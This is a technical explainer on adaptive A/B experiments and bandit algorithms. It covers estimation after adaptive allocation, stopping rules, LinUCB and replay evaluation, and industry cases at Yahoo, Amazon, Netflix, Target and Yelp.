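The weights √e make each visitor contribute about equally to the variance, whatever happened earlier. A late result from the trailing arm counts about 2.2 times as much as an early one, instead of five times. A second version gives even less weight to periods when the arm was unlikely to be shown. In simulations, 95% intervals around both estimates contained the true value about 95% of the time, while ordinary intervals contained it far too rarely when the arms performed similarly.

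The method requires accurate records of the probabilities, an end date set in advance, and probabilities that do not shrink too fast. In their simulations, Hadad and colleagues kept each arm's probability above t^(−0.7) divided by the number of arms. With two buttons and 20,000 visitors, that minimum guarantees only about 31 showings of A. These would produce one or two sign-ups, too few for any reweighting to give a useful estimate.

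### Intervals that allow daily checking

A 95% interval from a fixed test is valid only if the team looks at it once, at the planned end. Each extra look raises the risk of a false positive. If two buttons are identical and the team tests at the 5% level after each of ten days with equal traffic, stopping at the first significant result, it has about a 19% chance of declaring a false winner.

Always-valid intervals, also called confidence sequences, solve this because they are wide enough that, with 95% probability, they contain the true value throughout the trial. A team can check them as often as it likes and stop for any reason. The idea goes back to Herbert Robbins, and Hadad and colleagues tested a modern version by Steven Howard and others. The method works for any allocation rule, including UCB rules that leave no usable probabilities in the log. However, the team must know a limit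 on the rewards or on their variance.

With 20,000 visitors split equally, a well-tuned interval of this kind extends about 0.98 points either side of the estimated difference, compared with 0.63 for the ordinary one. Narrowing it to the ordinary width takes about 2.4 times as much traffic. The interval doesn't correct the estimate at its centre, which can still be too high if the team stops because the results look good.

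### Collecting better data during the trial

A minimum traffic share is the simplest way to keep learning about weaker arms. In the sign-up example, guaranteeing A 10% of 20,000 visitors gives it at least 2,000 showings. This halves the standard error compared with 500 showings but loses 15 more sign-ups. However, the minimum keeps sending visitors to an arm even when it is clearly bad.

Li, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward*, explore more only while the arms look similar. Their method draws a possible rate for each of two arms from its posterior. If the draws differ by less than a threshold chosen by the team, a coin toss picks the arm. Otherwise, the method makes fresh draws and uses ordinary Thompson sampling. These are the results for 785 students and a threshold of 12.5 percentage points:

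| Outcome | Equal split | Thompson sampling | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, identical arms | 5% | 13% | 7% |
| Power, 45% against 55% | 80% | 56% | 79% |
| Share given the better arm, 45% against 55% | 50% | 86% | 69% |
| Share given the better arm, 40% against 60% | 50% | 95% | 89% |

At similar false-positive rates, the mixture had an average power of 92%, compared with 84% for minimum traffic shares, and earned slightly more reward. It works less well when an arm has very bad luck, because the draws then differ widely and the coin tosses become rare, just when that arm should be shown more. The threshold also has to suit the product. Twelve points would be far too high for sign-up buttons, where one point is a large difference.

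### Best-arm identification and top-two Thompson sampling

Some teams don't need to know how much better the winner is, but do need to name it reliably. This is best-arm identification. In one form of the problem, the number of visitors is fixed and the algorithm tries to minimise the chance of an error. In the other, the team sets an acceptable error rate δ and the algorithm tries to stop as soon as possible. For two arms with normal rewards and a small δ, the shortest possible trial takes about this many visitors on average:

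(8s² / gap²) × ln(1/δ)

Here s is the standard deviation of a single response. For the sign-up buttons, this is about 19,200 visitors at an error rate of 1% and 28,700 at 0.1%.

Ordinary Thompson sampling takes much longer because it sends nearly everyone to the leader. Top-two Thompson sampling, proposed by Daniel Russo, fixes this with a small change:

1. Draw a rate for each arm from its posterior and call the arm with the highest draw the leader.
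2. Repeat the draws until a different arm comes out highest, and call it the challenger.
3. Show the leader with probability β and the challenger otherwise.

Suppose buttons B, C and A have a 70%, 25% and 5% chance of being best. Ordinary Thompson sampling uses these as the traffic shares. With β at one half, the top-two rule gives B 49%, C 42% and A 9%, so most visitors help to show whether B or C is better. With only two arms, the same setting splits traffic equally. Amazon's elimination method has a similar aim but gives equal shares to all the arms it hasn't dropped.

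### The trade-off between regret and estimation error

If the platform shows A n times, it loses about gap × n sign-ups (the regret), and the error in the estimated difference is roughly s/√n. Multiplying the error by the square root of the regret cancels n. In the table for 20,000 visitors, this product is 2.2 with 500 showings of A, 2.3 with 2,000 and 2.5 with 4,000. It reaches 3.2 only at the equal split, where uncertainty about B also matters.

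David Simchi-Levi and Chonghuan Wang proved that no clever algorithm escapes this relationship. Apart from logarithmic factors, for any allocation rule and estimator there are some reward rates for which:

estimation error × √regret ≥ a constant

Halving the estimation error multiplies the regret by about four. A design is Pareto-optimal if no other design lowers either the error or the regret without raising the other. *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (2024) extends this idea to cases where one user's version affects other users, and *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) extends it to combinations of arms.

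The trade-off changes when users differ. *Beyond ATE* (2025) considers a platform where one version is clearly better for half of the users and the versions are nearly equal for the other half. Finding the better version for the second half already causes a lot of regret, so the platform can explore more among the first half without changing the order of the total regret. This greatly improves the estimate, but a rule that only minimises regret would not do the extra exploration. If the versions are exactly equal for the second half, showing either one causes no regret there, and the regret from extra exploration among the first half is no longer negligible by comparison.

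Lin and colleagues give three practical rules for balancing precision and reward. One calculates the best split numerically at nearly every update. The other two mix an existing bandit, such as Thompson sampling, with some sampling for precision, using a simple formula for the proportions. All three reach the same long-run rate. In simulations, the numerical rule generally did best, but the mixtures need much less computation and are easier to explain.

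### Counting the trial and the rollout together

Regret and error rates leave out the people who see the chosen version after the trial. In Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, a team tests versions on part of a large population, stops when it likes and gives one version to everyone else. The aim is to minimise:

total cost = cost during the trial + loss from the final choice × people who see it afterwards

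The loss during the trial can include a penalty for every extra participant, because a long trial delays other work. Without that penalty, the best policy matches the Lai–Robbins rate. If every participant adds the same loss whichever arm they see, the problem becomes best-arm identification.

For two arms with equal variance, the best split depends on r, the charge per participant divided by the gap between the arms. The worse arm should get a share of √(r² + r) − r. If the charge for one more participant is 0.001 sign-ups and the gap is 0.01, r is 0.1 and the worse arm should get about 23% of the traffic. If r is 1, its share is about 41%. The team doesn't know the gap or which arm is worse when it starts, so an algorithm has to learn the split during the experiment.

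Qin and Russo prove that, with more arms, the evidence against every weaker arm should grow at the same rate, whatever the costs. Top-two Thompson sampling does this automatically, so the team only has to adjust β. In a simulation with six arms and 100 million people, lowering β from 1, the value that gives ordinary Thompson sampling, made the trial much shorter with almost no extra regret.

These results apply to very large audiences, where a wrong final choice would do far more harm than the trial. Qin and Russo warn that when the audience is small or the versions are nearly equal, it may be better to pick a version quickly and accept the risk of an error.

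Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, add the need to report the winner's effect. They compare two new versions with a control and choose the split that minimises:

gap² × chance of picking the wrong version + variance of the winner's estimated effect

Choosing between the two new versions works best with groups of fairly equal size, while measuring the winner's effect requires more people on the winner and the control. When the gap between the new versions is small, a wrong choice matters little, so the formula puts more weight on measuring the effect precisely.

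Xu and colleagues also subtract the expected upward bias from the winner's result. If two new buttons each have a true conversion rate of 6% and are each shown to 10,000 visitors, the winner's measured rate will be about 0.13 percentage points too high on average. If the true rates are 5% and 6%, the bias is close to zero because luck rarely decides the winner. The correction depends on the true gap, which the team has to estimate, and it assumes normally distributed outcomes.

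### Deciding when to stop

A useful stopping rule compares the loss from choosing now with the cost of learning more. To estimate the loss, the team draws a rate for every arm from its posterior, subtracts the leader's draw from the highest draw, and averages the result over many repetitions. Multiplying this by the future audience gives the expected number of sign-ups lost by adopting the leader today. The table assumes that B has converted 6% of its visitors so far and A 5%:

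| Showings of each button so far | Chance that A is better | Expected loss, 20,000 future visitors | Expected loss, two million future visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17% | 18 | 1,800 |
| 5,000 | 1.4% | 0.5 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 2 |

The expected loss is also the most that further testing could save. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 showings of each button takes 8,000 visitors and loses about 40 sign-ups if B really is one point better. A site with 20,000 future visitors could save at most 18 sign-ups by continuing, so it should adopt B at once. A site with two million could save up to 1,800, so it should continue, whereas a fixed significance level would treat both sites alike. After 5,000 showings of each button, the larger site should stop too, because going on to 10,000 would lose about 50 sign-ups to save at most 45.

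The calculation is only as good as the posteriors. They should come from comparisons within each period if behaviour changes from day to day. With many arms, flat priors make the luckiest one look too good, so the team should use a prior based on past tests. A workable procedure is:

1. Before the trial, set a minimum length of at least one full week, estimate how many people will see the winner, and decide whether anyone needs the size of the effect.
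2. At each update after that minimum, calculate the expected loss from adopting the leader.
3. Continue only if more data could save more than it would cost, including staff time and delays to other tests.
4. If the team only needs a good version, adopt the leader and don't report its average as a measured gain.
5. If someone needs the size of the effect, show the winner and the current version to equal numbers of new visitors, for a period set in advance.

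Estimating the difference between the two sign-up buttons to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 16,000 new visitors per button and loses about 160 sign-ups. The estimate should use only data from these visitors, because the bandit trial data may include lucky results that helped B win.

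## Choosing a version for each user and testing the whole system

The version that is best on average may not be best for every user. Suppose half of a platform's visitors use phones and half use desktop computers. Button A converts 6% of phone users and 4% of desktop users, while button B converts 5% and 7%. Across all visitors, A averages 5% and B averages 6%, so an ordinary bandit sends nearly everyone to B. Showing A on phones and B on desktops would convert 6.5% of visitors.

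A contextual bandit looks for such differences. Before picking an arm, it receives numbers that describe the user, called features, such as device type or the topics the person reads about. If there are only a few types of user, the platform can run a separate bandit for each. But twenty yes-or-no features define about a million types, most of which would have almost no data.

### LinUCB: a prediction plus a bonus

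Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced LinUCB, which learns the effect of each feature instead of each combination. Like other UCB rules, it shows the arm with the highest plausible reward, but it works out that reward for the user who has just arrived:

index = xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x is the list of the user's features, and θ holds the arm's weights, one for each feature. The first term is the predicted reward, each feature times its weight, added up. The matrix A records what kinds of user have seen the arm. The second term is a bonus that is large when few of them resembled this user, and α controls its size. Each arm has its own A and θ:

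A = I + sum over the arm's showings of xxᵀ

θ = A⁻¹ × (sum over the arm's showings of reward × x)

The identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, keeps the weights close to zero until there is enough data.

Suppose a news site describes readers by two features, the share of their reading that is about sport and the share about politics. It has shown an article about a cup final to 399 readers of sport alone, who clicked 60 times, and to 24 readers of politics alone, who clicked once. For this article, A has 400 and 25 on its diagonal, so the weights are 60/400 = 15% for sport and 1/25 = 4% for politics. The site has shown an election article to 399 readers of each kind, with 16 clicks from the sport readers and 48 from the politics readers. With α at 1, the indices are:

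| Reader | Cup final: prediction + bonus | Election: prediction + bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Sport only | 15% + 5% = 20% | 4% + 5% = 9% |
| Half and half | 9.5% + 10.3% = 19.8% | 8% + 3.5% = 11.5% |
| Politics only | 4% + 20% = 24% | 12% + 5% = 17% |

LinUCB shows the cup final article to the politics reader, despite the low predicted click rate, because few such readers have seen it. If the next politics readers also click on it 4% of the time, LinUCB switches to the election article after about 35 of them. It can also predict a click rate for the half-and-half reader, although nobody like that has seen either article.

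The prediction is a weighted sum, so it misses effects that depend on a combination of features. If a button works well only on phones at night, the team has to add a feature for that combination.

### Yahoo's news experiment

Yahoo's front page featured one article at a time from a pool that editors updated. In May 2009, Yahoo picked the article at random for a random part of its traffic. Li and colleagues used one day of this data to tune each algorithm's settings, including LinUCB's α, and about 36 million visits from a later week to compare the algorithms. They reduced over 1,000 facts about each reader to six features. Five measured how closely the reader matched each of five groups of readers with similar tastes, and the sixth was a constant.

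The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for random articles. These rates are for traffic on which the system shows each reader the article with the highest estimated click rate, while it explores on separate traffic. The last column gives results when the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data.

| Algorithm | All the data | 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ignoring features | 1.596 | 1.234 |
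| UCB, ignoring features | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| A separate UCB rule for each of the five groups | 1.781 | 1.398 |
| LinUCB | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB with some weights shared between articles | 1.730 | 1.482 |

LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than epsilon-greedy. It also got 11% more than a rule that always showed the available article with the highest overall click rate in the log, a rate nobody could have known in advance. The benefit therefore came from matching articles to readers, not just from finding popular articles sooner.

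Five separate UCB rules achieved most of this benefit without the linear model, coming within 1% of LinUCB, probably because about 85% of readers clearly belonged to one group. Sharing weights between articles helped when data were scarce, since the system could apply what it had learned from one sports story to the next.

### Replay: testing an algorithm on an old log

LinUCB never chose an article for a live reader in this experiment. Li and colleagues estimated its click rate by replay, which needs a log of randomly chosen articles:

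1. Take the next visit in the log and give the algorithm the reader's features and the list of available articles.
2. If the algorithm picks the article that the reader actually saw, keep the visit and let the algorithm learn from the result.
3. Otherwise, discard the visit and leave the algorithm unchanged.
4. At the end, divide the clicks by the number of visits kept.

This works because each article in the log was chosen at random, regardless of the reader or the algorithm. The kept visits are therefore a fair sample of the live traffic the algorithm would have received. The drawback is that with K articles only one visit in K matches, so a log of 40 million visits with 20 articles leaves about two million.

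Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, compared replay with live results at Yahoo. The replayed click rates for a live system over ten days were very close to its real ones, both for single articles and for whole days.

The check was less direct for algorithms that kept learning, because Yahoo's business rules sometimes forced an article onto the live page. For each day, the researchers divided each algorithm's replayed click rate by its live click rate, then compared the ratios with those of an unpersonalised algorithm. A line fitted to the ratios had a slope of 1.02 for a simple model that grouped readers by age and gender, and 1.11 for a more personalised model. They considered this good agreement. But if the second line passes through zero, replay misjudged the more personalised model by about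 11% relative to the unpersonalised algorithm, which is almost as large as LinUCB's gain. Replay is therefore safer for choosing which algorithms to test live than for replacing the live test.

A single replay can also mislead, however long the log is. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that picks one of two arms at random, with equal probability, and then keeps it forever. If one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, the algorithm's average reward is 0.5 across runs, but each run gives either 0 or 1. The algorithms they tried varied much less, with a standard deviation over 100 runs on random halves of a log of about 2.4% of the click rate for epsilon-greedy and below 1.5% for UCB and LinUCB.

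### Live results at Amazon, Netflix and Target

The same kind of model can describe the parts of a page. *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (Hill, Nassif and colleagues, 2017) tested a message that promoted an Amazon service. The message had three possible images and two versions of the title, the bullet points and each of two buttons or links, which makes 48 layouts. The model estimates an effect for each piece of content and for each pair of pieces, which takes 21 independent numbers instead of 48 separate rates. Thompson sampling then chooses the layout. The model can include user features, but the live test didn't use any.

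For 12 days, Amazon divided traffic equally between the pairs model, a bandit with 48 unrelated arms, and five small bandits that each chose one part of the message. The small bandits settled on a layout in three days and the pairs model in nine, while the 48-arm bandit hardly settled. Hill and colleagues estimated that a fixed test of all 48 layouts would have needed 66 days to detect a 5% difference.

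Sales were 21% higher with the winning layout than with the median layout, though a little of that difference may be luck, since the winner was the best of 48. The small bandits found the same layout as the pairs model, so modelling the pairs didn't improve the result in this test. But Hill and colleagues found that some pieces of content did affect each other on the mobile version of the page.

Netflix uses contextual bandits to choose the image that represents a film or series. *Artwork Personalization at Netflix* (Chandrashekar, Amat and colleagues) gives the example of *Good Will Hunting*. Someone who watches many romances might see its leading couple, while a fan of comedies might see Robin Williams. If the reward counted every play, the system would favour images that misrepresent the film, because people start watching before they find out that the image misled them. Netflix therefore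 judges an image by the quality of the viewing that follows, so it gets little credit for a play the viewer soon abandons. Its designers also try to supply only images that represent the title fairly, and the system limits how often a person's images change.

Netflix chose its best candidates by replay, then compared them in an A/B test with bandits that picked one image for everybody. The personalised versions did better, especially for titles that a member had not interacted with before, but Chandrashekar and colleagues do not publish the size of the gain. Basilico's talk *Artwork Personalization at Netflix* (2018) reports that the live gains were smaller than the replayed ones because titles compete for attention. If a better image draws someone to one film instead of another, replay counts an extra play for the first film, but total viewing stays the same.

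A recent deployment at the American retailer Target had uneven results. Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, used LinUCB to choose and order seven rows of recommendations from 18 candidates on product pages. A click earned a reward of 1. The A/B test lasted almost two weeks and compared LinUCB with a fixed order that was the same for all products and users:

| Change compared with the fixed order | Website | App |
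|---|---|---|
| Click rate | +4.9% | +2.4% |
| Items added to carts, per visitor | +1.5% | +1.1% |
| Share of visitors who bought something | +2.2% | +0.2% |

App users clicked more, but their purchases hardly increased. Rath and colleagues point out that app users are mostly loyal, logged-in customers, while many website visitors are new. The team plans to include purchases in the reward.

The test also can't show how much of the gain came from personalisation and how much from finding a better fixed order. After the first few days, LinUCB put two rows, "Users also Viewed" and "Discover More Options", at the top far more often than others. A fixed page with those rows at the top might have produced part of the gain.

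### A contextual bandit is itself a feature

Spotify gives a related example of a shop that personalises its "Buy Now" button using each customer's age, location and basket. The shop no longer has one best button for everyone, but a system that chooses one for each customer. In Spotify's view, that system is a product feature rather than a way of running experiments, so the shop should test it against the old button or an earlier version of the system.

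The measured benefit of personalisation depends on what the system is compared with. In the phone and desktop example, the personalised system converts 6.5% of visitors, compared with 5% for the old button, A. Giving everyone B would achieve two thirds of that gain. Personalisation adds only the remaining half a percentage point, which has to justify the cost of collecting features and maintaining a model. By the standard formula for a fixed test, detecting that half point takes about 36,700 visitors per group, roughly ten times as many as detecting the full difference from A.

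### Why one run of a bandit counts as one result

The standard formula assumes that visitors' outcomes are independent. This is reasonable when comparing two fixed buttons but not two learning algorithms, because early luck affects what every later visitor sees. In an extreme example, the greedy rule chooses between version A, with a sign-up rate of 5%, and version B, with 6%. It gets stuck on A in five runs out of eleven, so a run of 20,000 visitors produces about 1,000 sign-ups if it sticks on A and about 1,200 if it doesn't. The standard deviation between runs is about 105 sign-ups, but the standard formula, applied to one run, gives about 32.

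*Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Meng, Chen and Gao, 2026) treats a whole run of a bandit as a single observation. An A/B test of two bandits, even with thousands of users in each group, therefore shows only which did better in that run. To learn which would do better on average, a platform has to restart both many times, with new users each time.

### Artificial Replay

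Meng and colleagues propose a design called Artificial Replay that makes each comparison cheaper. It works as follows:

1. Run the first algorithm on real users and keep a list of each arm's results, in order.
2. Start the second algorithm with no data. Whenever it picks an arm, give it the oldest unused result from that arm's list.
3. If the list has run out, show the arm to a new user and record the result.

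Yahoo's replay discards visits where the logged arm differs from the one the algorithm chose, while Artificial Replay uses a new user when it has no recorded result left for the chosen arm. To compare two algorithms, it needs only enough real users for each arm to cover the algorithm that showed that arm more often. In an illustration with three arms and ten rounds per algorithm, the two runs take 12 users instead of 20.

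The saving is large because good algorithms soon show nearly everyone the best arm, so most of the results the second algorithm needs are already on the list. With one million visitors each, UCB1 shows button A about 114,000 times and KL-UCB about 11,800 times. Artificial Replay can test both algorithms with about 1.1 million visitors, instead of the two million needed to test them separately.

Artificial Replay also makes the comparison more precise, because both totals contain many of the same lucky and unlucky results, which cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. Meng and colleagues prove that the estimated difference is correct on average and doesn't depend on which algorithm runs first. Over 20,000 visitors, UCB1 loses about 44 more sign-ups than KL-UCB. If each algorithm shows each button its typical number of times, the standard deviation of that difference is about 46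 sign-ups with separate runs and about 21 with Artificial Replay.

The proofs assume an ordinary bandit with fixed reward rates. If users behave differently at weekends, a result from Tuesday is a poor substitute for one from Saturday. The proof of greater precision also requires that the number of times an algorithm shows worse arms doesn't vary too much between runs. UCB1 meets this condition, but some other common rules do not.

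### When two algorithms learn from the same data

Companies that test two algorithms against each other often train both on one shared log, because separate logs require more engineering work and give each algorithm less data. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) examine when this makes the wrong algorithm win. They describe an earlier field experiment in which one group's algorithm recommended more recent content. The other group's algorithm stayed the same, but its users also began to see and consume more recent content because their algorithm was learning from the first group's clicks.

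The danger is greatest when one algorithm explores too little. Suppose a platform compares the greedy rule with epsilon-greedy, with ε at 10%, and lets them share data. Both soon identify B as the better button. The greedy rule then shows B to all its visitors, while epsilon-greedy keeps sending 5% of its visitors to A and loses about 10 more sign-ups per 20,000. The greedy rule wins the test only because it uses data from the other algorithm's exploration. When the platform later uses the greedy rule alone on a new pair of buttons with the same sign-up rates, it loses an average of 91 sign-ups per 20,000 visitors.

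Li, Wang and Wang prove that the greedy rule's regret stays below a constant when it shares data with epsilon-greedy or a UCB rule, but grows in proportion to traffic when it runs alone. If one algorithm does worse because it explores too much, the test still ranks the two correctly when they share data. For epsilon-greedy and UCB rules that explore too much, the estimated difference also has the right order of magnitude.

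They suggest a check that fits the way companies usually launch new algorithms. The team gradually gives the apparent winner a larger share of users and tracks the average result across all users in both groups. If that average falls, the winner was probably benefiting from the other algorithm's exploration. The team must account for seasonal changes, since each increase happens at a different time.

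### New bandits against mature ones

Keeping the data separate can produce the opposite error if one algorithm has had longer to learn. *Lessons from A/B Testing on Bandit Subjects* (Ma, 2022) describes this problem at Yelp, a review site for local businesses. Yelp runs a separate bandit for each advertiser to find the photo that gets the most clicks. A selection step first cuts the advertiser's photos to a short list, and Yelp wanted to test a new model for that step.

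In Ma's example, the photos in the old list have click rates of 0.2%, 1.5% and 1.0%, and those in the new list have rates of 0.3%, 2.0% and 1.0%. The new list is better, but its bandit has no data yet, so it shows all three photos about equally, while the old list's bandit already shows its best photo most of the time. On the first day, the old list therefore gets a click rate of 1.3% and the new one 0.9%. Erasing the old bandits' data would make the test fair, but the whole system would perform worse while they relearned.

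Yelp's first solution was to count a bandit's results only after it had finished most of its learning. Yelp considered a bandit to have reached that point once the best photo's 80% interval had not overlapped with any other photo's for seven days. If several photos were still in contention, their intervals had to have shrunk to less than a fifth of their starting width.

This rule introduced a different bias. Bandits with more traffic finish sooner, and they tend to belong to advertisers with larger budgets or in busier places. Nearly all the old bandits had finished, but only some of the new ones had, so the two groups no longer contained similar advertisers.

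To reduce this bias, Yelp can pair similar advertisers and randomly give one of each pair the new model. It then drops any pair in which either bandit hasn't finished. Ma warns that some bias may remain, and that the result gives little weight to advertisers with low traffic. The design also takes a lot of work, so Yelp first runs an ordinary A/B test and ignores the early days. The new model starts this test at a disadvantage, so Yelp accepts it if it wins and uses the paired design only when necessary.

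### A checklist for a running system

A team can check a bandit or a personalised system with four routine measures:

1. **Keep a small random slice of traffic permanently.** The system should give these users a randomly chosen version, whatever it has learned. The slice provides data for replay and shows whether the versions' true rates are changing. Basilico similarly recommends reserving some data for a simple rule such as epsilon-greedy, as a check on the main bandit. With buttons at 5% and 6%, a 1% slice loses about 50 sign-ups per million visitors compared with giving everyone B. It may need to be larger when there are many arms. With 20 arms and ten million visits, replay keeps only about 5,000 visits from a 1% slice, so an estimated click rate of 5% is typically off by about 0.3 points.

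2. **Record the probability of every choice.** Netflix's log also includes the images that were available and the facts about the member at that moment. Analysts need the probabilities for inverse-probability weighting, and should check that they are right. If the log gives an arm a 30% chance on 10,000 visits, the arm should appear about 3,000 times, give or take 46. LinUCB, like other UCB rules, leaves no useful probabilities, which makes the random slice more important.

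3. **Run a trial with identical arms.** The team enters the same version twice under different names, so any reported difference is an error. Uneven traffic alone is not a fault under Thompson sampling, but a 95% interval for the difference should exclude zero in only about one trial in twenty. The team can get many such trials cheaply by taking random-slice visitors who saw one version, dividing them into two groups by coin toss and replaying the algorithm. More than ten false winners in 100 replays would happen by chance only about once in a hundred times. A personalised system should also do no better than random choice on identical arms. If it appears to, the team may be judging it on the same data that it learned from.

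4. **Compare the system with the best single version.** The team should pick that version using data from the random slice, then run a fixed test with new users to avoid the upward bias in the winner's old score. The test should measure outcomes that matter more than the reward, such as purchases, and report the main groups of users separately, since an average would have hidden how little Target's app users gained. If the system's advantage does not cover the cost of running it, the platform can give everyone the single version.
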